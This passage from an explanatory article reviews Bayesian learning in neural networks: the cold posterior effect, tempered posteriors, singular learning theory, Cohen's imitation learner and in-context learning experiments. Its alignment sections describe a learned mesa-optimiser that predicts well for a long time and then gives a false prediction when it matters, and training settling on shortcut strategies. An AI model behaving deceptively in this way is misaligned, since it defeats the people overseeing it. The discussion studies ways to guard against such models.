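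Sampling therefore probably explains much of the original result for the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues also reran the 2020 code with its default settings and got 85.5 per cent accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81 per cent originally reported. The two studies are not perfectly comparable, because the original used a prior variance of 1 and the later one used about 1/40. Even the long runs did not explore all of the posterior over the weights, but separate runs gave similar predictions for most test cases.

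### Data augmentation

On CIFAR-10 the 2020 code did reproduce the effect, and Izmailov and colleagues traced it to data augmentation, which shows a network randomly flipped and shifted copies of each training image. They tested networks with and without augmentation, using two ways of normalising the signals inside the network: batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and filter response normalisation, which does not.

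| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Yes | Filter response | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| No | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No | Filter response | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps in the first two rows and hurts in the last two. Augmentation raises accuracy by about one percentage point or less under the standard posterior (T = 1), but by six to nine points at T = 0.1.

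One explanation is that the augmented copies add information while the likelihood still counts each image once, and a lower temperature compensates. If this fully explained the effect, a likelihood that handled the copies properly should remove it. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, cites Nabarro and colleagues (2022), who built such a likelihood and still found the effect. When Zhang used a useless augmentation that scrambled the images' pixels, sharpening the posterior made the sampled networks worse on average, so it matters whether the copies carry real information about the task.

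### Curated labels and overstated noise

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the problem comes from how people build benchmark datasets. They tend to keep images with clear labels and drop the doubtful ones, so the remaining labels are less noisy than the model assumes.

Suppose three people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they agree. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for a single labeller, the probability that all three say "cat" is 0.8³, or 0.512. The correct likelihood for an image kept with this label is therefore the usual one raised to the power 3, which is what a learning rate of 3 produces. Using that learning rate would then be ordinary Bayesian inference that accounts for how the images were selected, rather than overcounting the data.

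Zhang proves a more general version of this. Any tempered posterior is also a standard posterior with a different likelihood and a different prior. For two classes and η = 3, the new likelihood turns a forecast of 0.8 into

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.985,

and the new prior favours networks that are confident about the training images, whatever their labels. This makes a cold posterior respectable on paper, but it doesn't tell anyone which temperature to use. The new prior also depends on the training inputs, which is hard to defend as a belief held in advance.

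A natural way to test the curation explanation is to add label noise back. According to Zhang, Aitchison did this and found that the cold posterior effect weakened. In experiments with handwritten digits, Zhang doubled the log odds inside the network, so that the model assumed less noise from the start, and cooling then helped less. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect.

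### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the cold posterior effect came from the prior, which gave every weight an independent normal distribution with variance 1. They drew networks from this prior and found that a typical one put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. This makes the prior implausible, but the effect persisted at every variance they tried, from 0.001 to 10.

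Other results on the prior are mixed. Izmailov and colleagues found that three families of prior gave similar accuracies on the film reviews, between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent. Zhang cites a study by Fortuin and colleagues in which priors that allow occasional large weights reduced the effect in simple networks but not in convolutional ones, which are common in image recognition.

By 2021, several of the proposed explanations for the cold posterior effect had worked. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone. The effect was therefore unlikely to have a single cause, and researchers later looked for what the causes had in common.

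### Cooling helps when the standard posterior underfits

Zhang and three colleagues argue that the standard posterior fits the data too loosely in all of these cases. They define the training loss as the total log loss on the training data, averaged over the networks in the posterior. As η rises, the posterior gives more weight to networks that fit the training data better. The training loss falls at a rate equal to the variance of the log loss among those networks, so it can never rise. If a slightly larger η also lowers the loss on new data, Zhang calls this underfitting.

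A second theorem gives the direction in which the forecasts change. Take the posterior, update it on one new observation, and average the result over all the observations that might come next. Then

rate of change of expected log loss at η = 1 equals (training loss after the update) − (training loss before it).

Sharpening the posterior helps if one more observation would, on average, make it fit the old data better, and flattening it helps if the observation would make that fit worse.

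Forecasters A and B show that either sharpening or flattening can help. Their mixture forecasts best when B has a weight of 0.625. If the prior was even and the data so far have given B a weight of 0.55, one more case raises that weight, on average, to about 0.565. This moves it further towards the forecaster that the data already favour, so sharpening helps, and η = 2.5 would bring the weight to about 0.625. If the data have instead given B a weight of 0.9, one more case lowers it, on average, to about 0.867, so flattening helps, and the best η is about 0.23. The hypothesis class is misspecified in the same way in both examples, and only the posterior differs.

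Zhang's linear regression tests used exact posteriors, which rules out sampling error. Each training set had five points, fewer than the number of coefficients.

| What the model gets wrong | Model's assumption | Truth | What improves the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little noise | Variance 0.15 | Variance 1 | A flatter posterior |
| Too much noise | Variance 3 | Variance 1 | A sharper posterior |
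| Prior too narrow | Coefficients near 0, with variance 0.5 | Coefficients equal to 1 | A sharper posterior |

The first two rows follow the rule for normal models with a fixed variance, in which the right η is the assumed variance divided by the true variance. This gives 0.15 in the first row and 3 in the second. Using this η corrects the posterior for the coefficients, but the forecasts still include the wrong amount of noise. With 50 points instead of five, cooling made much less difference.

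This also explains the conflict with SafeBayes. Misspecification alone does not determine whether η should be raised or lowered. The posterior in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment overfitted, so it needed a smaller η. An image classifier with clean labels, a restrictive prior or informative augmented copies tends to underfit, so it needs a larger η.

The network results are mostly consistent with the idea that cooling helps more when a network underfits. A small digit classifier with a very narrow prior (a standard deviation of 0.0005) had a high training loss and gained a lot from cooling. It gained much less with a standard deviation of 1. A network with about 546,000 weights also gained less than one with 108,000, as expected if larger networks underfit less.

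Wenzel and colleagues had found the opposite, that larger networks perform best at lower temperatures. Zhang replies that Wenzel and colleagues' experiment tempered the prior as well as the likelihood. In that case cooling also strengthens the prior, so the training loss need not fall. The reply is mathematically sound, but it means that the theorem does not directly cover the experiment that started the debate.

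A larger η always lowers the training loss, so the account classifies any posterior that benefits from a slight increase as underfitting by definition. It usefully sorts the proposed causes by their effect on the fit, but does not explain why a given posterior fits badly. It also considers only small changes around η = 1, as Zhang acknowledges, so it can miss cases where only a large change would help.

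### Cold posteriors in deep Q-learning

van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found the effect in a setting with no curated labels and no augmentation. In deep Q-learning, a network learns by trial and error to predict how much future reward each action will bring. A Bayesian version can draw one network from its posterior, act on that network's predictions for a while, and then draw another, so that its uncertainty leads it to explore. A cold posterior understates the uncertainty and ought to explore badly.

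Lower temperatures nevertheless gave higher scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, even on the game for which van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned the settings at T = 1. At T = 0, where the sampler only searches for the single best-fitting network, agents also did better on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration.

The trained weights had more extreme values than would be likely under a normal prior. Replacing that prior with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, raised scores at T = 1. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks raised them further, and in three games they almost matched the scores at T = 0. Neither change helped the agents much at T = 0, so the better priors seem to have fixed a problem specific to the full posterior.

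The evidence on the likelihood is weaker. The usual model assumes that prediction errors follow a normal distribution, and statistical tests rejected this assumption in every environment. When van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with the error distribution of an already trained agent, agents at T = 1 did better than agents at T = 0 in every game but one, where the agents learned nothing. But all these agents did much worse than those with only a better prior. The cold posterior effect disappeared largely because the new likelihood made learning harder at T = 0.

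### Temperature can also correct an approximation

Many Bayesian neural networks approximate the true posterior with a distribution that is easier to compute, and the best temperature then depends partly on the approximation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that a common approximation, which treats all the weights as independent, can make forecasts too uncertain. In the normal case, a suitable temperature below 1 recovers the exact posterior's forecasts. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (2026) finds that an overly simple approximation can cause overfitting in linear regression even when the prior and likelihood are not at fault, and that the best temperature again depends on how flexible the approximation is. A network that performs best at T = 0.1 may therefore have a good model but a poor approximation to its posterior.

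Other new results are consistent with the idea that the right direction of tempering depends on the fit. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) analyses a generative model simple enough to solve exactly, in which the best temperature is above 1 when the prior is weak and below 1 when it is strong. A small experiment with a Bayesian image-generation method on artificial data showed the same shift. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) studies the search for the best setting of an expensive system. Its rule estimates the learning rate from prediction errors as the search proceeds, and under misspecification the rate settles below 1, which is consistent with SafeBayes.

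### One trained network is not a posterior

Developers normally train one network and use it, so there is no collection of networks for a temperature to reweight. The experiments are connected to ordinary training only as T approaches zero, when the posterior concentrates on the networks with the lowest U. At T = 0, a basic version of Wenzel and colleagues' sampler is identical to a standard training algorithm. Good results from cold posteriors therefore show that networks with a low training loss often predict well, but not that training picks networks with the probabilities a posterior would give them.

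A trained network can differ greatly from a typical network sampled from the posterior at T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small digit classifier and added heavy noise to the test images. The trained network classified nearly 60 per cent of them correctly, while a single network sampled at T = 1 managed only about 20 per cent. At T = 0.001, the sampled networks did about as well as the trained one.

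Individual networks from the posterior also lacked the good calibration of their average. On some photographs, they switched between giving the true class a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. A developer who deployed only one of those networks would get overconfident predictions that averaging would have corrected.

The experiments also compared temperatures only by forecast quality or game scores, so, like the theorems on calibration, they cannot show which internal strategy training favours.

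## The argument that training selects internal strategies as a posterior does

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use singular learning theory to study which internal strategy, or way of computing its predictions, a network learns. This branch of statistics describes which regions of a network's parameter space a Bayesian posterior favours, and they suggest that ordinary training may favour similar regions. They are concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to try to do what people want. Even if the training data single out the wanted behaviour, training could settle on a simpler strategy that departs from it.

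### How a posterior trades accuracy for simplicity

Take a small region of parameter space around a solution u. Its posterior weight depends on the likelihood averaged over the region, with the prior as weights. Minus the logarithm of that average is the region's free energy, so a region with lower free energy gets more of the posterior. For n independent samples,

free energy ≈ n × (average log loss at u) + λ × log n,

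where λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that is lower for broad, robust solutions.

The second term comes from volume. The settings whose expected loss is within ε of the loss at u fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. After n samples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best keep much weight. Their volume shrinks like n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. Suppose there is one parameter, w. If moving w away from zero raises the loss by w², λ is 1/2. If it raises the loss by w⁴, the basin has a flatter bottom and λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first basin is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide.

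In a regular model, where the best parameters are unique and any small change to them raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change, λ is half the number of parameters. The formula then gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. Neural networks are singular, meaning that many parameter settings give the same predictions, and λ can be much lower. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) works through a network model with three parameters and a λ of 3/4, half the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

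Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple solution has an average log loss 0.01 nats higher than an accurate one and a λ that is 20 lower. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The log odds in favour of the simple solution are then 20 × log n − 0.01 × n.

| Samples | Advantage from simplicity | Cost of higher loss | Log odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 10 | +128 |
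| 10,000 | 184 | 100 | +84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 230 | 1,000 | −770 |

The crossover is abrupt and falls near 19,800 samples. At 19,000 samples the odds are about 1,100 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 21,000 they are nearly 60,000 to 1 for the accurate one. The exact position is uncertain because the formula leaves out smaller terms, such as how much prior weight each region started with. If those terms add 10 to the log odds, the crossover moves by about 1,100 samples.

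The argument has most force for small datasets and for strategies that differ only on rare inputs. With the same complexity gap of 20 and ten trillion samples, the posterior favours the simple solution only if its extra loss over the whole dataset is below about 600 nats. If each error adds one nat, the simple solution can make about 600 errors in ten trillion samples. With 10,000 samples, it can make about one error in every 54 samples. Real networks could have much larger complexity gaps, but the extra loss per sample still has to be tiny when the dataset is huge.

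### More data favours the accurate solution

In Grünwald and Langford's classification problem, more data never led to the good classifier being selected, because the bad classifier that fitted the sample by luck took more bits to specify as the sample grew. Its complexity therefore grew along with the evidence against it. Here the competing solutions stay the same as data arrive, and the complexity penalty grows only like log n, so any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs it. The solution favoured early on here is also too simple and fits the sample worse, whereas the lucky classifier was too complex and fitted the sample perfectly.

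If the two strategies have the same loss, as they do when they give identical predictions on every input the training distribution can produce, more data only increases the odds for the simpler one. With a complexity gap of 1, a hundred times more data makes the odds a hundred times larger. Both strategies may be perfectly calibrated on that distribution and still behave differently outside it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect shortcuts to have the advantage in alignment, because human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, and a heuristic that complies on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but the whole comparison depends on λ, which they don't estimate for either kind of strategy.

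Tempering shifts the crossover but doesn't remove the trade-off. A learning rate of η replaces n with ηn in the formula, so η = 1/2 moves the crossover to about 39,600 samples, and a cold posterior with T = 0.1 moves it to about 1,980. Slower learning protected SafeBayes from overfitting, but here it means the posterior needs more samples before it stops favouring the inaccurate solution. If the two losses are equal, no fixed positive η changes which strategy the posterior favours.

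### What the theorem assumes about the truth

Watanabe proves the free-energy formula under conditions that real networks may not meet. One is that all the best-fitting parameters give the same predictions. Another concerns f, the extra log loss that a parameter setting incurs on a single observation compared with the best setting. Near the optimum, the average of f must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the average of f², so the chance variation in f must shrink as its average shrinks.

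This second condition holds if the class contains the truth or if the model is regular. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives the same two sufficient conditions. But Watanabe notes that the condition fails in general when the truth lies outside the class and the model is singular. A neural network trained on real data is normally in that position. The formula might still be a good approximation there, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

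For a fair coin, models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same expected loss, so the average of f is zero. Yet each toss moves the log odds between them by 0.405, so the average of f² is 0.164, and no multiple of the first average can bound the second. After 10,000 tosses the log odds have a standard deviation of about 40, while a complexity gap of 1 would contribute only about 9, so chance affects which model wins far more than simplicity does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) studies the free energy in cases like this, where several different distributions fit equally well. The rule that the simpler strategy wins a tie is therefore safest when the strategies make the same predictions, and a poor guide when they are equally wrong in different ways.

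### From a posterior to gradient descent

Even where the theorem holds, it describes a posterior, and developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters it finds need not be the most probable ones. They put forward a hypothesis: as training proceeds, it favours the solutions that a posterior would favour as data accumulate, with training steps in the place of samples. Nothing in the theorem justifies that substitution, since extra steps may only revisit old data. Their evidence is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one. (The simpler solution was the one that generalised, and the complex one memorised, so a preference for simplicity isn't always bad news.)

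The idea that gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling is older. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares gradient descent with the Langevin equation, which describes the noisy downhill movement that Wenzel and colleagues used to sample from the posterior. Gradient descent would follow the same equation if its noise were constant during training and equally strong in every direction, with a temperature set by the scale of the noise. In real training the noise isn't constant, because it almost disappears once the network fits every example almost perfectly.

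*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes more modest use of the resemblance between training and Bayesian inference. With a constant step size, stochastic gradient descent moves towards an optimum and then keeps moving around near it. With well-chosen settings, the points it visits there approximate samples from a posterior. This helps to estimate uncertainty around one solution, but it can't show why training reaches that solution rather than a distant one.

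Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the resemblance directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained standard networks many times, each time until the network made no errors on the training set, and estimated how often training arrived at each function, meaning each pattern of outputs. They also estimated each function's posterior probability given zero training error. The two probabilities correlated well, and the same tiny fraction of functions dominated both. Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depend on the optimiser.

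This is the best evidence here for the step from posteriors to training, but it doesn't test the trade-off in the free-energy formula. Every function in the comparison fitted the training labels perfectly, so none gave up training accuracy for simplicity. The comparison also doesn't distinguish between internal strategies, because two networks that compute the same outputs by different procedures count as one function.

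Later evidence is less favourable. Izmailov and colleagues trained a digit classifier in the ordinary way, and it performed far better on noisy images than a typical network sampled from the posterior. The two kinds of network can therefore generalise very differently.

Another reason to doubt the argument is that a posterior weighs every region of parameter space, while gradient descent starts at one point and moves in small steps. The solution it finds therefore depends on which ones it can reach from there. A solution with low free energy may be hard to reach, and a network that has settled into a simple solution may stay there long after the posterior would have shifted to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats it as a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

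### Acting only when plausible models agree

If a learner really did keep a posterior, it could protect itself against bad hypotheses by checking whether the leading ones agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such a learner. It imitates a demonstrator, usually a person, and works as follows:

1. Keep a posterior over models of the demonstrator, updated only on choices that the demonstrator made.
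2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

They prove that the probability of asking tends to zero, and they prove an upper bound on the probability that the imitator causes an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

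In the paper's toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The hypothesis class has about half a million models, one of which is correct. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. About three steps in eight involve a client request, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4 per cent of client requests.

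Cohen presented the work in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment concerns mesa-optimisers, learned models that pursue goals of their own. Such a model might predict well for a long time and then give a false prediction when it matters. Under Cohen's rule it can't cause an action alone, because every other model on the shortlist must also give that action some probability. The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true model of the demonstrator has some prior weight, and it requires α to be small enough to keep that model on the shortlist. Cohen defends realizability by arguing that the imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates.

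The two forecasters show why this matters. Suppose A and B are the only models of a demonstrator who says yes 75 per cent of the time in the first half of the cases and 25 per cent in the second. For a case in the first half, the lowest probability either model gives is 0.5 for yes and 0.1 for no, so the imitator asks for help 40 per cent of the time. With α = 0.01, A drops off the shortlist when its weight falls below 1 per cent, which takes about 120 observed answers at the average rate. After that, the imitator copies B, says yes in 90 per cent of first-half cases, and never asks again. Because it learns only by asking, it cannot correct the error.

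Even with a true model in the class, the imitator might have to ask a very large number of questions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this in the comments with a scenario of N hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer and only the true one differs. On every other decision, a single bad hypothesis differs from the rest. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, because each has one hypothesis against all the others, so it has to ask all N times. The number of questions then grows like one over the true hypothesis's prior weight, which could be astronomically small. Cohen agreed that his bound was no better than this, but he thought the scenario preposterous in practice, since most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes early and drop out.

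Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, replied by sketching a rule that would need fewer questions. She assumed that the true hypothesis has prior weight at least δ, that malign hypotheses have total weight at most ε, and that all hypotheses make definite predictions. The learner answers only if all remaining hypotheses agree or one answer leads by more than ε in weight, and otherwise asks a question. While the remaining weight is much more than ε, each question eliminates about half of it. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 1,020 if ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion. Christiano accepted the solution for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people, but thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule useless.

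### Whether efficient learners must approximate Bayes

Participants also disagreed about whether this is relevant to neural networks. One side objected that the Bayesian learner is safe because it tracks a huge number of hypotheses, while gradient descent returns only one, the easiest to find that performs well. If the search reaches a deceptive model first, the existence of a correct one in the class offers little protection.

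The other side replied that any effective learner has to approximate Bayes, meaning that it needs about as little data as a Bayesian with a sufficiently rich prior. If so, there is no sharp distinction between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and a method with provable error bounds might be achievable.

Both claims could be true, because a learner can match a Bayesian's total log loss, as guaranteed for the predictive mixture, and still hold only one hypothesis at a time. A bound on loss doesn't give the learner other hypotheses to check against that one, or determine which internal strategy produces its predictions.

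Someone could try to get the extra hypotheses by training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. The sceptics expected such networks to be highly correlated, in which case they could all make the same error without triggering a request for help. Christiano added that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many of them could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by ε/δ.

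### Sets of distributions and worst cases

Kosoy's own research programme addresses the realizability assumption. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the resulting theory, starts with a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and estimates it from past tosses. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate tends to one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate swings between about one third and two thirds forever. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't appear in the next run.

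Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent rates each action by its lowest expected payoff over the set and picks the action with the highest rating.

The introduction illustrates the rule with a bet. Two yes-or-no questions are each equally likely to have either answer. An opponent called Omega picks one of them and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with whether he is right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega predicts both Bob and the answers well, and picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he is right about both questions, which happens a quarter of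 the time, and he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way that Omega might choose. Whatever answers she plans to give, she would expect to lose money by betting under some distribution in her set, so she declines and loses nothing.

Bob's problem comes more from his hypothesis class than from Bayes' rule. If he had given some weight to the hypothesis that he loses three bets in four whatever he answers, 50 rounds would favour it over his original view by about 700 to 1, going by the average log odds. The introduction describes this kind of hypothesis as an odd causal structure to have to believe in. Ingrid's advantage is that she is safe from the first round onward and doesn't have to guess what form the trouble will take.

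Ingrid's caution also makes her refuse good bets. If Omega picked questions at random, each bet would be worth 5 cents on average, and she would turn them all down. The same happens with ordinary forecasts. Suppose her set contains every probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.9, and someone offers a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the answer is yes. At the true frequency of 0.75, the ticket is worth 15 cents more than it costs, but she refuses it because at 0.5 she would lose 10 cents on average. Someone also has to choose the set. If it is too wide, the worst case is so bad that the guarantee is worth little, and if it is too narrow, it can exclude the truth, as Bob's class did. This approach is also a theory of how an agent should form beliefs and make decisions, so getting a trained network to follow it would take a further step.

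### In what sense a large network is misspecified

Whether any of this is needed for large networks depends on whether their hypothesis class is misspecified in a way that matters. Strictly speaking, the class is misspecified. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that nobody believes an image network learns the exact distribution of the images it is trained on. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds a computational version of Demski and Garrabrant's point: no agent can hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has.

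A commenter there questioned how much this limits learning. Suppose an unknown rule labels each network of points with either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, but a learner who can choose the examples can identify the rule from one network with every pair connected, because the first rule gives the total number of points and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class that is both broad enough to be useful and practical to learn will contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but a predictor of text or images only needs probabilities close to the true frequencies, given what it can see.

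By that standard, a large network may be only slightly misspecified. It can represent very complicated functions, including smooth corrections of its own forecasts, so its model class probably contains something close to the corrected B. The example with A and B included no such predictor, so it exaggerates the danger for predictions on the training distribution. Grünwald and Langford's posterior could fail even when misspecification was arbitrarily slight, but their model class contained infinitely many bad classifiers.

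Training can reach only some of the predictors a network can represent. If gradient descent never gets near the accurate predictor from its starting point, the result may be as miscalibrated as if the network couldn't represent it. This kind of misspecification depends on the optimiser and the starting point as well as the architecture, and the theorems on posteriors don't cover it.

Misspecification mostly doesn't explain which internal strategy training selects. The training data record outcomes but don't determine how a predictor should predict them, so a class that contains the exact truth can contain it many times, as different procedures with identical outputs on the training distribution. The free-energy argument applies most cleanly to these procedures. Adding a corrected B to the class would fix B's miscalibration, but a network that already predicts perfectly only gains more ways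 to compute the same predictions when it is given more parameters.

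## Experiments on which strategy small transformers learn

To find out which strategy training selects, researchers need a problem where they know the candidate strategies in advance. They have built many such problems for small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They fix a set of tasks, such as a few hundred regression problems with different coefficients, and generate training sequences that each contain examples from a single task. The network has to predict new values from the earlier ones. The sequence doesn't name the task, so the network has to infer it from the examples, an ability called in-context learning. The researchers then test the network on tasks outside the training set.

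### The memorising and generalising predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks with two ideal strategies. The memorising predictor does exact Bayesian inference over the training tasks, giving each the same prior weight. The generalising predictor also uses Bayes' rule, but its prior is the broad distribution from which the researchers drew those tasks. Since every training sequence comes from a training task, no predictor has a lower expected training loss than the memorising one.

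An example with two training tasks shows the difference. In each task, x is either 1 or −1, and y equals a slope times x plus noise with variance 1. The slope is −1 in one task and 1 in the other. The generalising predictor uses a normal prior over slopes, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose a sequence comes from a new task with slope 0.2. Each example moves the memorising predictor's log odds for slope 1 over slope −1 by 2xy, which is 0.4 on average. After 200 examples the expected log odds are 80 in favour of slope 1, with a standard deviation of 28. The predictor therefore assigns almost all its probability to slope 1 and predicts an expected squared error of 1. Its actual expected squared error is 1 + 0.8², or 1.64, and its 95 per cent intervals contain only 87 per cent of outcomes.

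| Expected squared error | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, after 4 examples | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| New task, after 200 examples: claimed | 1.00 | 1.005 |
| New task, after 200 examples: actual | 1.64 | 1.005 |

The memorising predictor is coherent throughout. During training, its class contained the true slope and its forecasts were calibrated. On the new task its class is misspecified, so its posterior settles on the slope in that class nearest the true one. Forecaster B had a different fault, since B was miscalibrated on the same data used to select B. A better predictor for new tasks may already be available to the network, but the training data favour the memorising one, and more sequences from the same two tasks would only favour it more strongly.

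### A posterior over strategies

Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks in three settings, on 4 to 4,096 tasks and usually for 100,000 steps. In "balls and urns", the network is given a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. In linear regression, it predicts the next y. In classification, it is given noisy items with labels and labels another item that resembles one of them. A memorising network outputs the label it learned in training, while a generalising one copies the label of the similar item in the sequence.

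Networks trained on few tasks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on many tasks ended up close to the generalising one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, networks often generalised first and memorised later. It is odd that they generalised at all, since the generalising predictor has a higher training loss than the memorising one.

To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as Bayesian updating over the two strategies:

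log odds of memorising over generalising = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap).

N is the number of training steps, and the loss gap is how much lower the memorising predictor's average training loss is than the generalising predictor's. The complexity gap is log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the estimated sizes, in bits, of programs for the memorising and generalising predictors. The network's forecast should be the average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds. Only α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour.

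The trade-off resembles the one in the free-energy formula, but the complexity gap stays fixed during training. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence accumulate more slowly than in standard Bayes. This is in effect a tempered posterior whose learning rate falls as training continues, but slowly enough that the posterior eventually favours memorising.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which a network should switch to memorising:

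N* = [complexity gap / (γ × loss gap)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap would quadruple the time before the switch. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap, so the switch comes much later. In the balls and urns setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks with up to 128 tasks for 100,000 steps, but allowed 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. The last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted.

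The fit is very good overall. Wurgaft and colleagues checked it in 72 combinations of setting, network size, sequence length and task dimension, each with 11 training runs. They fitted the three parameters to 80 per cent of the combinations of task count and training time, and held back the rest.

| Setting | Average match with the network's predictions | Correlation between the fitted weight on memorising and the network's closeness to it |
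|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

These results show that a simple formula can track a network's behaviour without access to its weights. They don't show that training performs Bayesian inference, because two of the fitted parameters correct for departures from it. Without α, the formula predicts memorisation far too early, and without β, it penalises complexity far too heavily. The comparison also uses only sequences from training tasks, so it doesn't test the formula on the new tasks where miscalibration would appear.

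### Where the complexity measure fails

The weakest part of the formula is its measure of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any stored numbers it needs, compressed the result with four standard algorithms, and took the smallest file size as the predictor's complexity. A memorising predictor for thousands of urns needs a long table, so its complexity is high.

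This measure failed in classification with 16-dimensional items. When there were few items to remember, the two programs compressed to about the same size and had similar losses, so the formula gave little advantage to either, but the networks memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that remembering a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the sequence, although the two programs are about equally long in Python. When they multiplied the generalising program's size by five in the three affected conditions, the fit improved, but the formula still gave memorising too little weight in some cases.

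The factor of five comes from the networks' observed behaviour, so it isn't a prediction. To explain which strategy a network learns, a complexity measure has to reflect what is simple for that network. Wurgaft and colleagues call this requirement a crucial limitation of their analysis.

Many networks also stopped partway towards memorising when the formula predicted they would continue. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training sometimes fixed this. But in one regression experiment, the fix worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000, even though a posterior does not depend on the number of warm-up steps.

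### Solutions that appear and then vanish

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied more closely the temporary stage in which transformers generalise. Their tasks were regressions with eight coefficients, and each sequence contained 16 examples. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. The number of training tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768, and another version used a new task for every sequence.

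| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Closest strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Generalising |
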